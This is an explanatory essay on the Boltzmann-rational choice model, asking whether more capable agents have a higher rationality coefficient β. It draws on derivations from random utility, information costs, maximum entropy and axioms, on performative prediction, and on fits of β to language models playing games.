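# Does greater capability mean a lower effective temperature in Boltzmann-rational models?

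## The Boltzmann-rational model and the claim about capable agents

The Boltzmann-rational model describes an agent that tends to choose better options over worse ones but does not always choose the best. It is named after the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics, which relates the probability of a physical state to its energy and to the temperature. Economists call the same formula logit choice, and machine-learning researchers often call it softmax. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The formula's rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. A common way to represent a more capable agent is to raise β. Whether this is right depends on what β measures, which is not obvious.

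### The formula and its limits

Suppose an agent has to pick one of several options. The value of an option a, written Q(a), is how much the agent can expect to gain in total by taking it. For a one-off choice between cash prizes, that is just the prize. In a longer task, such as finding a way through a maze, it is the immediate reward of a step plus whatever the agent can expect to collect afterwards. The choice probability P(a) is how often the agent would take a if it faced the same choice many times over. The model ties the two together:

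P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu. The usual shorthand is P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)).

In this model, choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. The ratio of the probability of option a to that of option b is exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))), so adding 10 to every value doesn't change the probabilities. Adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the first two either.

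At β = 0 every option gets the same weight and the agent chooses at random. As β grows without bound, the best option (if there is only one) takes all the probability, and the agent becomes an exact maximiser. Everything between is a matter of degree. Take three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5:

| β | Takes the 1.0 option | Takes the 0.9 option | Takes the 0.5 option | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
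| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.97 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 1 in 22,000 | practically never | 1.00 |

In the row for β = 10, the agent still misses the best option more than a quarter of the time, but it almost never makes the mistake that loses a lot of value, and it gives up only 3% of the value available. The more value an error loses, the less likely the model makes it, which is a large part of the model's appeal over a cruder one in which the agent errs at a fixed rate and then picks any option regardless of its value.

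### Where researchers use it

Researchers use the formula to draw inferences from choices that are good but imperfect. The clearest case is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants (its reward function) from what it does. As early as 2007, Ramachandran and Amir modelled an expert's actions with this formula in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the coefficient as their degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose actions of high value, and treated its inverse as a temperature.

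In a related method, people compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating it, and the developer trains a reward model to fit their comparisons. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace how this became a standard way to fine-tune large language models. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual rule connecting rewards to comparisons, is the two-option case of the Boltzmann formula.

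Game theorists write the coefficient as λ. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, worked out what happens when every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call λ the precision and plot the choice curve at two values. A player whose better option pays 5 more than the alternative takes it about 73% of the time at λ = 0.2, and practically always at λ = 2. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey leave open whether the noise comes from bounded rationality or from variables that the player can see and the economist cannot. They say the second view is more common in applied economics.

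### The claim as an argument

Capability means how well an agent achieves a given objective across a range of tasks. The case for giving capable agents a high coefficient is short:

1. Capable agents make fewer mistakes than less capable ones.
2. In the Boltzmann-rational model, β governs how often an agent makes mistakes.
3. So capable agents have a high β.
4. In the limit, as capability grows, they choose like an exact maximiser.

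An agent's effective temperature is 1/β, where β is fitted to the agent's behaviour, whatever mechanism produced that behaviour. The claim is that more capable agents have lower effective temperatures.

People seldom state this argument explicitly. More often, they build it into a definition. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to the true objective as an agent optimises an imperfect proxy for it harder. They measured optimisation pressure in two ways. One was the Boltzmann temperature, with a lower temperature meaning more pressure, and the other was the weight on a bonus for spread-out choices. In 19.3% of their experiments, across a range of small simulated environments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the pressure increased. This is a useful finding about the effect of changing these parameters, but extending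 it to more capable agents requires assuming that greater capability has the same effect.

Pitis proves that, in any finite decision problem with ordinary discounting of future rewards, an agent's actual expected return never falls as β rises. This supports the argument, and the last column of the table shows the same pattern on a small scale. For a one-off choice among n options, the shortfall from perfect play is also at most (ln n)/β, so a high enough β guarantees performance as close to perfect as one likes.

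This result shows that a higher β leads to better performance, but the argument needs to show that better performance implies a higher β. That follows if two agents differ only in β, but it doesn't necessarily follow if they also differ in how well they work out what their options are worth. Ramachandran and Amir, like Karwowski and colleagues in the Boltzmann version of their dial, compute Q assuming optimal play from the next step onward. An agent in that model knows exactly what each option is worth and makes mistakes only when choosing. Premise 2 is therefore true almost by construction inside the model, but how many real mistakes occur only at the moment of choosing is an open question.

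### Why the size of β matters

A wrong coefficient is a problem first of all for anyone inferring values from choices. Suppose an agent takes the 0.9 option from the menu above. This choice has a probability of 36% at β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 at β = 100. An observer who is wrongly confident that β = 100 will conclude that the agent values the options differently, when it only made a slip.

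The other consequence concerns how sharply behaviour responds to small changes. With two options whose values differ by x, the formula reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)),

where p is the probability of taking the first. Differentiating gives the rate at which p changes with x, which is βp(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, the rate can never exceed β/4. It reaches that bound when the two options are tied.

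This rate is the agent's sensitivity, and its maximum is proportional to β. If two options are tied and one improves by 0.01, the agent's probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 50.2% at β = 1, to 52.5% at β = 10, and to 73% at β = 100. An exact maximiser would choose the improved option with certainty, even if the improvement were only a millionth.

However, a very cold agent reacts strongly to small changes only when the options are nearly tied. When the gap between the options is 0.1, the rate is about 0.25 at β = 1 and about 2 at β = 10, but less than 0.005 at β = 100, because the agent already chooses the better option almost every time. Whether this sensitivity causes trouble depends on how often the agent faces near-ties.

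### People who respond to predictions

Some situations push people towards a tie. When a traffic service forecasts an empty road, drivers take it and the road fills. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use this as an example of a self-negating prediction. They trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would undermine themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon proved that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. For a single number between 0 and 1, this follows from the intermediate value theorem.

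That settles whether a self-consistent forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. The natural method is to publish a model, watch what people do, fit a new model to the new data, and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the area, worked out when this process settles. Their condition involves three quantities:

- ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they give rise to are at most εd apart. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance: the least probability-times-distance one has to shift to turn one into the other.)
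- γ measures how strongly curved the loss function is, that is, how firmly the data pull the fitted model towards a single best answer.
- L is a smoothness constant, which limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. Perdomo and colleagues write it as β, a letter already taken here.

Refitting converges to a unique stable model whenever ε < γ/L. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εL/γ, so after k rounds at most (εL/γ)^k of the original distance is left. The curvature of the loss brings successive fits closer together, while people's reactions move them further apart. The condition ensures that the first effect is larger. Perdomo and colleagues also built counterexamples showing that refitting can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped.

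Boltzmann-rational drivers make the role of the coefficient plain. Let θ be the published forecast of the share of drivers who will take a certain road, and let taking the road be worth ½ − θ to each driver, against 0 for staying off it. Each driver then takes the road with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(θ − ½))).

The forecaster fits by squared error, so the next forecast is the share of people who turned up last time. The self-consistent forecast is ½ at every finite β. Squared error has γ = 2 and L = 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. The bound from the previous section gives ε = β/4, so refitting converges whenever β < 4.

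At β = 2, refits starting from a poor forecast of 0.90 give 0.31, 0.59, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.49, with the error roughly halving each time once it is small. At β = 10, refits starting from 0.51, which is nearly right, give 0.48, 0.56, 0.35, 0.82, 0.04 and 0.99, and the forecast then alternates indefinitely between about 0.01 and 0.99. A forecast of ½ is still self-consistent, but refitting moves the forecast away from it. The swings are smaller just above the threshold. At β = 5, the forecast ends up alternating between about 0.14 and 0.86.

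With exact maximisers, even a self-consistent forecast may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which everyone takes the road if the forecast is below ½ and nobody does otherwise. Refitting then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast between them comes true either. Step 4 of the argument therefore differs from assuming a very high β, because a stable forecast exists at any finite β but may not exist in the limit.

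Capability explains less of this behavior than the example suggests. Crossing the threshold removes a guarantee, but what happens next depends on the direction of the feedback. If drivers were drawn to busy roads instead of empty ones, refitting at β = 10 would still settle, at one of two extremes depending on where it started. The forecaster can also counter the swings by fitting to data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this method converges for a broader class of problems. In the traffic case, at least for forecasts that start close to ½, pooling the last two rounds equally raises the limit from β = 4 to β = 8. Pooling m rounds raises it to 4m, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every β.

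A more basic reservation is that ε describes drivers as a group. A thousand drivers who make no errors but differ slightly in their tolerance for traffic can produce the same gradual curve as a thousand identical drivers who choose noisily. Refitting converges equally well in both cases. Precise individual choices produce a sharp jump in the aggregate curve only if the drivers are also indifferent between the options at the same point.

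### When exact maximisers share a target

People do agree about the tie when an institution publishes a cutoff. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, studied people who can alter their features, at a cost, to win acceptance from a yes/no classifier such as a lending rule. A person who knows the rule and responds perfectly either moves exactly to the boundary or stays put. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the resulting population must either be unchanged or have a discontinuity. It also has an empty stretch just below the cutoff, since anyone close enough to cross has crossed. Differences between people do not remove the discontinuity here, because they change who moves but not where they move to.

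A stable cutoff exists if everyone responds perfectly or if nobody responds at all. But in the one-dimensional case that Jagadeesan and colleagues analysed, if some people but not all never respond, no stable cutoff exists and refitting oscillates. In principle, one such person in a thousand is enough. This happens because the only people left in the otherwise empty stretch below the cutoff are those who never respond. When the cutoff is high, most of them deserve acceptance, so the institution gains accuracy by lowering it. The others then adjust to the lower cutoff, the data change, and the institution has reason to raise it again.

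Real populations mostly don't look like this. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, whose distribution appeared continuous even though 620 was a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. This is weak evidence about rationality, since lenders look at other things and borrowers can't fine-tune a score. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants who could see the exact coefficients of a decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but with a lot of scatter. New York's high-school exit exams are probably the most telling case. The distribution of scores jumped at the passing marks while teachers could adjust scores during grading, and the jumps vanished once reforms from 2012 largely took that power away. This suggests that sharp responses are possible when someone has both full information and full control, and a more capable agent would presumably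 have more of both.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose letting each person respond perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This smooths the population's response and restores stable cutoffs, even when some people never respond. The noise differs from Boltzmann noise because people are wrong about the cutoff but choose optimally given what they believe. Within a broad class of behavioural models, an institution that plans for exact maximisers sets the strictest cutoff, and so places the greatest burden on the qualified people who have to clear it.

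### Where the premises are open to attack

One objection to premise 1 is that a capable agent may vary its choices on purpose, as a poker player does to stay unpredictable, so behaviour that looks like error can be part of playing well. An objection to premise 2 is that many mistakes come from bad planning or false beliefs rather than noise at the moment of choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, such as settling for an option that is good enough. The inference in step 3 faces the problem, which Pitis stresses, that choice data reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. A higher fitted coefficient may therefore mean that an agent chooses more sharply or merely that it has more at stake.

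## Four derivations of the coefficient, and what each implies about capability

Psychologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists derived the Boltzmann formula in different ways, and β means something different in each derivation. It may describe how noisy an agent's judgements are, how much effort thinking takes, how much reward an observer expects the agent to collect, or how much a designer wants the agent to value having options. A more capable agent has a higher β under some of these interpretations but not all.

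### Random errors in the values

In a random utility model, the agent adds a random error to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, with normally distributed errors. The economist Daniel McFadden later showed that the model becomes Boltzmann-rational if the errors instead follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities.

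Suppose the errors are independent and each error e satisfies

P(e ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

We can define a waiting time T(a) = exp(−β(Q(a) + e)) for each option, so that the option with the highest noisy value has the shortest wait. T(a) then follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(βQ(a)), like the time until a radioactive atom decays. If the waiting times are independent, the chance that option a has the shortest one is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), which is the Boltzmann formula.

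The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/β. For the earlier options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, a β of 10 gives a standard deviation of about 0.13, slightly more than the 0.1 gap between the best two options.

If the errors are the agent's own misjudgements, greater capability does mean a higher β, because an agent that estimates values more accurately makes smaller errors. But the errors may instead stand for things that the agent knows and the observer doesn't, and greater capability won't shrink those. For example, a commuter might take the slower train because a friend rides it, which would look like a mistake to an economist who records only fares and travel times.

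When both kinds are present and independent, their variances add. If each has a standard deviation of 0.13, the fitted β is about 7. If the agent stopped making mistakes altogether, β would rise only to 10, a ceiling that depends on the observer's data.

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012), in *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, point out that game theorists originally used the second reading, deriving the logit equilibria for purely rational players who are unsure of one another's utilities. They also complain that economists have never justified the Gumbel distribution and use it because it makes the algebra tractable.

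Pitis mentions a possible justification. An agent that plans ahead may make noisy estimates of many continuations of each option and keep the highest. Under suitable conditions, the error in that maximum is roughly Gumbel. If the errors in single estimates have exponential tails and the continuations are equally good, the maximum has much the same spread whether the agent compares a hundred continuations or a million. A wider search would therefore not raise β, though more accurate estimates would.

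### A price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from an agent with a default policy p₀, which describes what it would do without thinking. Thinking moves it to a different policy p, at a cost. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, is higher for less probable targets, and adds up over successive steps. Together, these assumptions imply that the cost is logarithmic in probability.

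*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) interprets the cost in terms of random search. An agent that draws options at random until it hits a target with probability p needs 1/p draws on average. The cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the expected number of draws adds one bit.

The agent then maximises its expected value minus the cost of leaving the default:

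Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At the maximum, Q(a) − (1/β) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) has to be the same for every option, which gives

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)).

With a uniform default, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. With any other default, an agent at β = 0 follows that default instead of choosing uniformly at random. Ortega and colleagues describe β as the exchange rate between information and value, with 1/β as the amount of value deducted for each unit of information. On the three-option menu, an agent with a uniform default uses 0.03 bits at β = 1 and 0.70 bits at β = 10. At β = 100, it uses almost all of the 1.58 bits needed to single out one option from three.

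So an agent that needs less effort for the same amount of thinking has a higher β. Ortega and Braun also give a case in which β is almost a direct count of computation. An agent draws m options at random from a continuous source and keeps the best. Its choices follow the formula above exactly, with the source as the default, β equal to m − 1, and the value of an option equal to the logarithm of its percentile rank. An agent that searches twice as much has roughly twice the β, provided the observer measures value by rank rather than payoff.

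However, an agent can also improve by having a better default. For example, an agent might have β = 1 and a default that puts 90% on the 1.0 option and 5% on each of the others. It would average 0.98, compared with 0.97 for an agent with β = 10 and a uniform default. An observer who wrongly assumed a uniform default would estimate the first agent's β at about 14.

This agent has a low effective temperature under that fit, but it is less sensitive to values than β = 14 suggests. If we swap the values of the best and worst options, its average drops to 0.57 because it mostly keeps doing what it did before, while the agent with β = 10 still gets 0.97. Behavior on the original task therefore doesn't show whether an agent is responding sharply to values or following a habit that suits the task.

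Practice can plausibly supply such a default. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, cites Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's result that when an agent faces many situations and is penalised for the information that links its actions to them, its best default is its average behaviour across those situations.

#### A fixed budget of bits

An agent may face a fixed limit on how much information it can use, instead of a penalty for each unit. Bhandari treats the two as versions of the same problem. With a fixed limit, 1/β is the multiplier on the constraint, or the extra value that one more unit of information would bring. Raising the limit raises β on a given task, but the relationship is much less consistent across tasks.

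Suppose that the agent has 2 bits, that one option is worth 1 and the rest nothing, and that the default is uniform. With 4 options, 2 bits are just enough to find the good one with certainty. With 1,024 options, certainty takes 10 bits. The agent could find the good option on one occasion in five and guess on the others, which would succeed about 20% of the time. It can do better, since the cost depends only on how far its overall choice probabilities move from the default. If q is the chance of success among N options and H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, the information it spends is

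log₂N − H(q) − (1 − q) log₂(N − 1).

Setting this to 2 gives q ≈ 29% for N = 1,024. The matching coefficient is β = ln(q(N − 1)/(1 − q)).

| Number of options | Chance of finding the good one | β |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | infinite |
| 16 | 71% | 3.6 |
| 64 | 50% | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 29% | 6.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 13% | 11.9 |

Every row describes the same agent with the same 2 bits. From 16 options upwards, the agent does worse as options are added, yet its β rises, because β reflects how much another bit would help, not how well the agent is doing. With a million options, another bit would help little, so β is high. At 1,024 options, a third bit would raise the success rate to about 40% and β to 6.5. This fits the claim that greater capability means a higher β, but only because the task stays the same.

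Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret Ortega and Braun's β as describing how much energy the agent can use to find out which actions are good. If that amount is fixed, β will generally change with the task, so a coefficient from one task may not apply to another. Ortega and Braun also allow that a different set of options may change both the default and β.

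### The observer's prediction

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for predicting a system from partial knowledge: among all the distributions that agree with the known facts, choose the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond them. Wolpert and colleagues apply the rule to players in games. Suppose that all an observer knows is what each option is worth and that the agent's average reward is K. The observer then maximises

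−Σ p(a) ln p(a) + β(Σ p(a)Q(a) − K)

over all distributions p. The solution is again p(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)), where β is whatever number makes the average come out at K. Wolpert and colleagues call rational people cold and irrational people hot in this sense, but they stress that the formula comes from requirements on the modeller's prediction and not from a theory of how people think.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used the same rule to learn taxi drivers' preferences from GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns, and required the predicted routes to match the drivers' average counts. In the resulting model, the probability of a route is proportional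 to the exponential of its reward, which is a weighted sum of the counts. The model has no separate β because the weights absorb it.

For the claim about capability, the key fact is what happens to the average reward as β changes. Differentiating gives

d/dβ Σ p(a)Q(a) = Σ p(a)Q(a)² − (Σ p(a)Q(a))²,

which is the variance of the reward under the agent's own choices. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. On the three-option menu it rises at a rate of about 0.04 per unit of β at β = 1, and about 0.003 at β = 10. Wolpert (2018), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, notes that unless all options are equally good, each average from that of random choice up to the maximum corresponds to exactly one β, counting infinity.

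If capability means average reward on a fixed task, and the agent's choices have the Boltzmann form, then more capable agents have a higher β by construction. This is the strongest support any of the derivations gives the claim, though it is close to a definition.

It also depends on the Boltzmann form being right. On the three-option menu, when an agent with β = 10 makes a mistake, it nearly always takes the second-best option. Another agent might take the best option 94% of the time and the worst one 6% of the time, which gives the same average. An observer who fits the model by matching the average will assign both agents β = 10, although the first makes frequent small mistakes and the second makes rare large ones.

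Wolpert also shows that an observer's best prediction can make rational players look irrational. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road will both keep left or both keep right. An observer who thinks left is 70% likely will give each driver a 30% chance of keeping right, even though the best response to someone who keeps left 70% of the time is always to keep left. The apparent noise comes from the observer's uncertainty about which convention the drivers share.

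### Axioms that leave β open

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a condition on choice probabilities called independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Pitis uses a stronger version, in which the ratio depends only on the difference between the two values. Call the ratio ψ(d) for a difference d. Comparing a with b and then b with c has to agree with comparing a with c directly, so

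ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂).

Pitis also assumes that better options get higher probability (monotonicity). The only increasing functions that satisfy the equation are then ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which is the Boltzmann formula. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, any increasing rule would satisfy the equation. John Yellott proved in 1977 that with three or more options and independent, identically distributed random errors, Luce's condition holds only when the errors are Gumbel.

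None of these axioms fixes β. What it means in Pitis's system comes from two further axioms, about the value of a whole menu. Improving an option must never make the menu worse, and the probability of choosing an option must depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Together with the others, these make the menu worth

V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(a)),

which equals the average value of the agent's choice plus 1/β times the policy entropy. Pitis interprets the extra term as the value of being able to choose, compared with having the same outcomes imposed at random. For n equally good options it comes to (ln n)/β. A menu of ten such options is worth 2.3 more than a single one at β = 1, but only 0.23 more at β = 10.

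Here β is a design choice about how much an agent should value having options, and it needn't depend on capability. One could even argue that a more capable agent should have a lower β. Part of Pitis's case for the extra term is that an agent with options can adapt to what it has learned. An agent that adapts well gets more out of its options, which would be a reason for a larger bonus and so a lower β.

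The bonus can also grow without limit. Pitis gives an example with a safe action and a risky one that subtracts 25 now but doubles the value of everything that follows. The best policy never takes the risky action and has a value of 20. Below a β of about 0.38, however, the bonus compounds and the equation for the agent's value has no finite solution.

#### Why return rises with β, and why the converse fails

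Pitis's proof that actual return never falls as β rises is short. Write J for an agent's expected return and H for its total entropy, discounted in the same way. An agent with coefficient β chooses its policy to maximise J + H/β. Take a colder agent with β₁ and a warmer one with β₂ < β₁. Each does at least as well by its own standard as the other's policy would:

J₁ + H₁/β₁ ≥ J₂ + H₂/β₁ and J₂ + H₂/β₂ ≥ J₁ + H₁/β₂.

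Adding these shows that H₂ ≥ H₁, and the first inequality then gives J₁ ≥ J₂.

The proof covers agents that plan with the bonus in mind. Many models in inverse reinforcement learning don't work that way. Besides the version that assumes optimal play from the next step on, Cundy and Filan describe one that allows for the agent's own future noise. To see the difference, let an agent either take 0.8 at once or enter a room with 1,000 options, of which one pays 1 and the others nothing. Its average return is then:

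| β | Assumes optimal play later | Allows for its own noise | Plans with the bonus for options |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | less than 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The agent that assumes optimal play does worse as β rises from 0 to 4, because it becomes more likely to enter the room while it still can't reliably find the prize there. The agent that plans with the bonus improves with every increase in β, as Pitis proved, but it does very poorly at low β because it values the room for the number of options inside.

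The converse does not hold, because an agent can get a higher return without having a higher β. In the table, the agent that allows for its own noise gets 0.76 at β = 4, while the agent that assumes optimal play needs a β of about 8 to match it. The first agent needs a lower β because it anticipates its own errors.

#### Duplicate options

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's condition in 1960, and his objection is now best known through an example about buses. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The Boltzmann formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the probability of driving falls from one half, even though the commuter has no new reason not to drive.

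Pitis gives a version in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula assigns a total probability of about 91% to the paraphrases and 9% to the other response.

Duplicate options also distort the coefficient. Suppose an agent chooses between options worth 1.0 and 0.5 and takes the better one 99.3% of the time, which means β = 10. If an observer lists the worse option as 1,000 trivial variants and the agent behaves as before, the fitted β rises to about 24, even though the agent is no more capable.

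One of the two standard repairs is McFadden's nested logit model, which sorts similar options into groups and gives each group its own coefficient, with a further parameter for the choice between groups. The other, from the information-cost derivation, splits an option's default probability when the option is split into finer ones. Ortega and colleagues show that this leaves the agent's choice and search effort unchanged. In Pitis's example, a default of 50% for the distinct response and 5% for each paraphrase restores an even choice between the two ideas. Both repairs require someone to decide which options count as the same.

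Even then, a sensible agent may violate the condition. Pitis considers Thompson sampling, in which an agent samples a value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest sample. If option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, each with even odds, the agent chooses a three times as often as b. If an option c that is certainly worth 3 is added, the agent chooses a only twice as often as b. The β that fits the ratio between a and b, based on their expected values, drops from 0.73 to 0.46, even though the agent's beliefs about both stay the same.

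In tasks with several steps, the modeller also has to decide whether the options are single actions or whole plans. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that applies the formula at each junction gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two. Their model applies it to complete routes and gives each a third. On the taxi data, the most likely route under their model covered 79% of the distance drivers travelled, slightly more than the 77% for the junction-by-junction model.

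## Why fitted coefficients are hard to compare between agents

Comparing two agents' effective temperatures means comparing their fitted coefficients, β, which depend on the units used to measure value. The product of β and value has no units, so an observer who measures value in dollars gets a β per dollar. An agent with β = 1 on that scale chooses the better of two prizes a dollar apart 73% of the time. If the observer measures value in cents instead, β drops to 0.01, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

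### Skill, stakes and strength of preference

Pitis points out that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. This follows from the formula, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a given β, Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the agent's reward function except for two kinds of change that don't affect its choices. One adds a bonus when the agent reaches a state and subtracts it, increased to offset discounting, when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither change is equivalent to doubling the rewards, so knowing β fixes their scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*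 (2024) proves the same result for agents that plan with a bonus for spreading probability across actions, given the weight on that bonus.

Suppose two people choose between prizes that differ by a dollar. One takes the larger prize 73% of the time and the other 88% of the time, so their fitted coefficients are 1 and 2. The second person's coefficient could be higher because they judge prizes twice as accurately, because a dollar matters twice as much to them, or because the experimenter promised them double the listed prizes.

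The same level of skill can produce very different coefficients. An appraiser whose errors are typically 10% of the price is off by about $10 on a $100 lamp and $10,000 on a $100,000 house. In the random-error derivation, the standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28/β, so β is about 0.13 per dollar for the lamp and 0.00013 per dollar for the house.

Psychiatric researchers meet this problem when they study anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure that often comes with depression. In one task, people judge whether a line is long or short, and the experimenter rewards correct answers for one length three times as often as for the other. When healthy people are unsure, they lean towards the answer that is rewarded more often, but people with high levels of anhedonia generally don't. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (Robinson and Chase, 2017) cites a meta-analysis that traced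 this difference to a higher temperature, but it also calls value and temperature "two sides of the same coin". Someone who cares little about the reward will choose in the same scattered way as someone who cares a lot but chooses noisily.

Noise can also make a preference hard to detect. Robinson and Chase ran 10,000 simulations of a person choosing between a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar, with different attitudes to risk. Cautious and bold choosers behaved very differently at low temperatures, but at high temperatures they all took the gamble about half the time. A researcher who ignored the temperature could therefore mistake a noisy group for one with an unusual attitude to risk.

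### Ways to fix the scale

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proposed one remedy, a calibration phase in which a person gets a known reward function and gives feedback based on it. The observer then picks the β that makes this feedback most likely. Because the observer chose the rewards, coefficients from different people are at least in the same units.

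Calibration doesn't separate ability from motivation, though. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a person can be made to adopt a given reward function. An able person who only partly cares about the assigned goal will still get a low β.

A calibrated coefficient may not carry over to another task either. Ghosal and colleagues simulated agents with systematic biases, all with the same noise, β = 1, relative to their own distorted view of the values. They then fitted β as though the agents saw the values correctly. The fitted β varied little across reward functions for short-sighted agents, but considerably more for agents that were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. Because the choice noise was constant, this variation came from the interaction between the agents' false beliefs and the task.

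The fitted coefficient also depends on how people give feedback. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give feedback on the same rewards in two ways, by choosing between two routes through a grid and by steering a route themselves with deliberately unreliable controls. The participants compared routes almost perfectly but had more trouble steering, so a single coefficient for each person would have mixed their judgement with the quality of the controls. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting such feedback, lists the task, the type of feedback, the stage of training and the user as likely influences on β.

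The other remedy is to normalise the payoffs. If we multiply β by the gap between the best and worst options in a typical decision, the units cancel. The result is the logarithm of the odds of taking the best option over the worst, but it depends on which options are available. For the agent with β = 10 choosing among options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the normalised coefficient is 5. Adding an option worth −1 raises it to 20, even though the agent would almost never take that option and otherwise chooses as before.

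### Coefficients from a bluffing game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) encountered most of these difficulties in one study, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had seven language models play 1,855 games against one another and against copies of themselves, and fitted λ, game theorists' name for β, in two of the games.

In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but the opponent may challenge it, and a player caught bluffing loses points. The other game was a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays more in the current round but mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. The five models with usable data in both games gave these results:

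| Model | Bluffs when holding 1, 2 or 3 | λ in the bluffing game | Normalised λ | λ in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 | 2.63 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.53 | 1.77 | 0 |

Some of these differences are well outside sampling error. The 95% interval is 0.93 to 1.31 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 to 0.58 for Claude Haiku. Their meaning is much less clear, as the last column shows. Taken literally, λ = 0 means choosing at random, yet GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5% of its rounds. This is probably because of the formula Pechon-Elkins and Chun used to value each move, which, over a whole game against a cooperative opponent, favours defection. A model that steadily cooperates goes against the formula, so its best-fitting coefficient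 is zero unless negative values are allowed.

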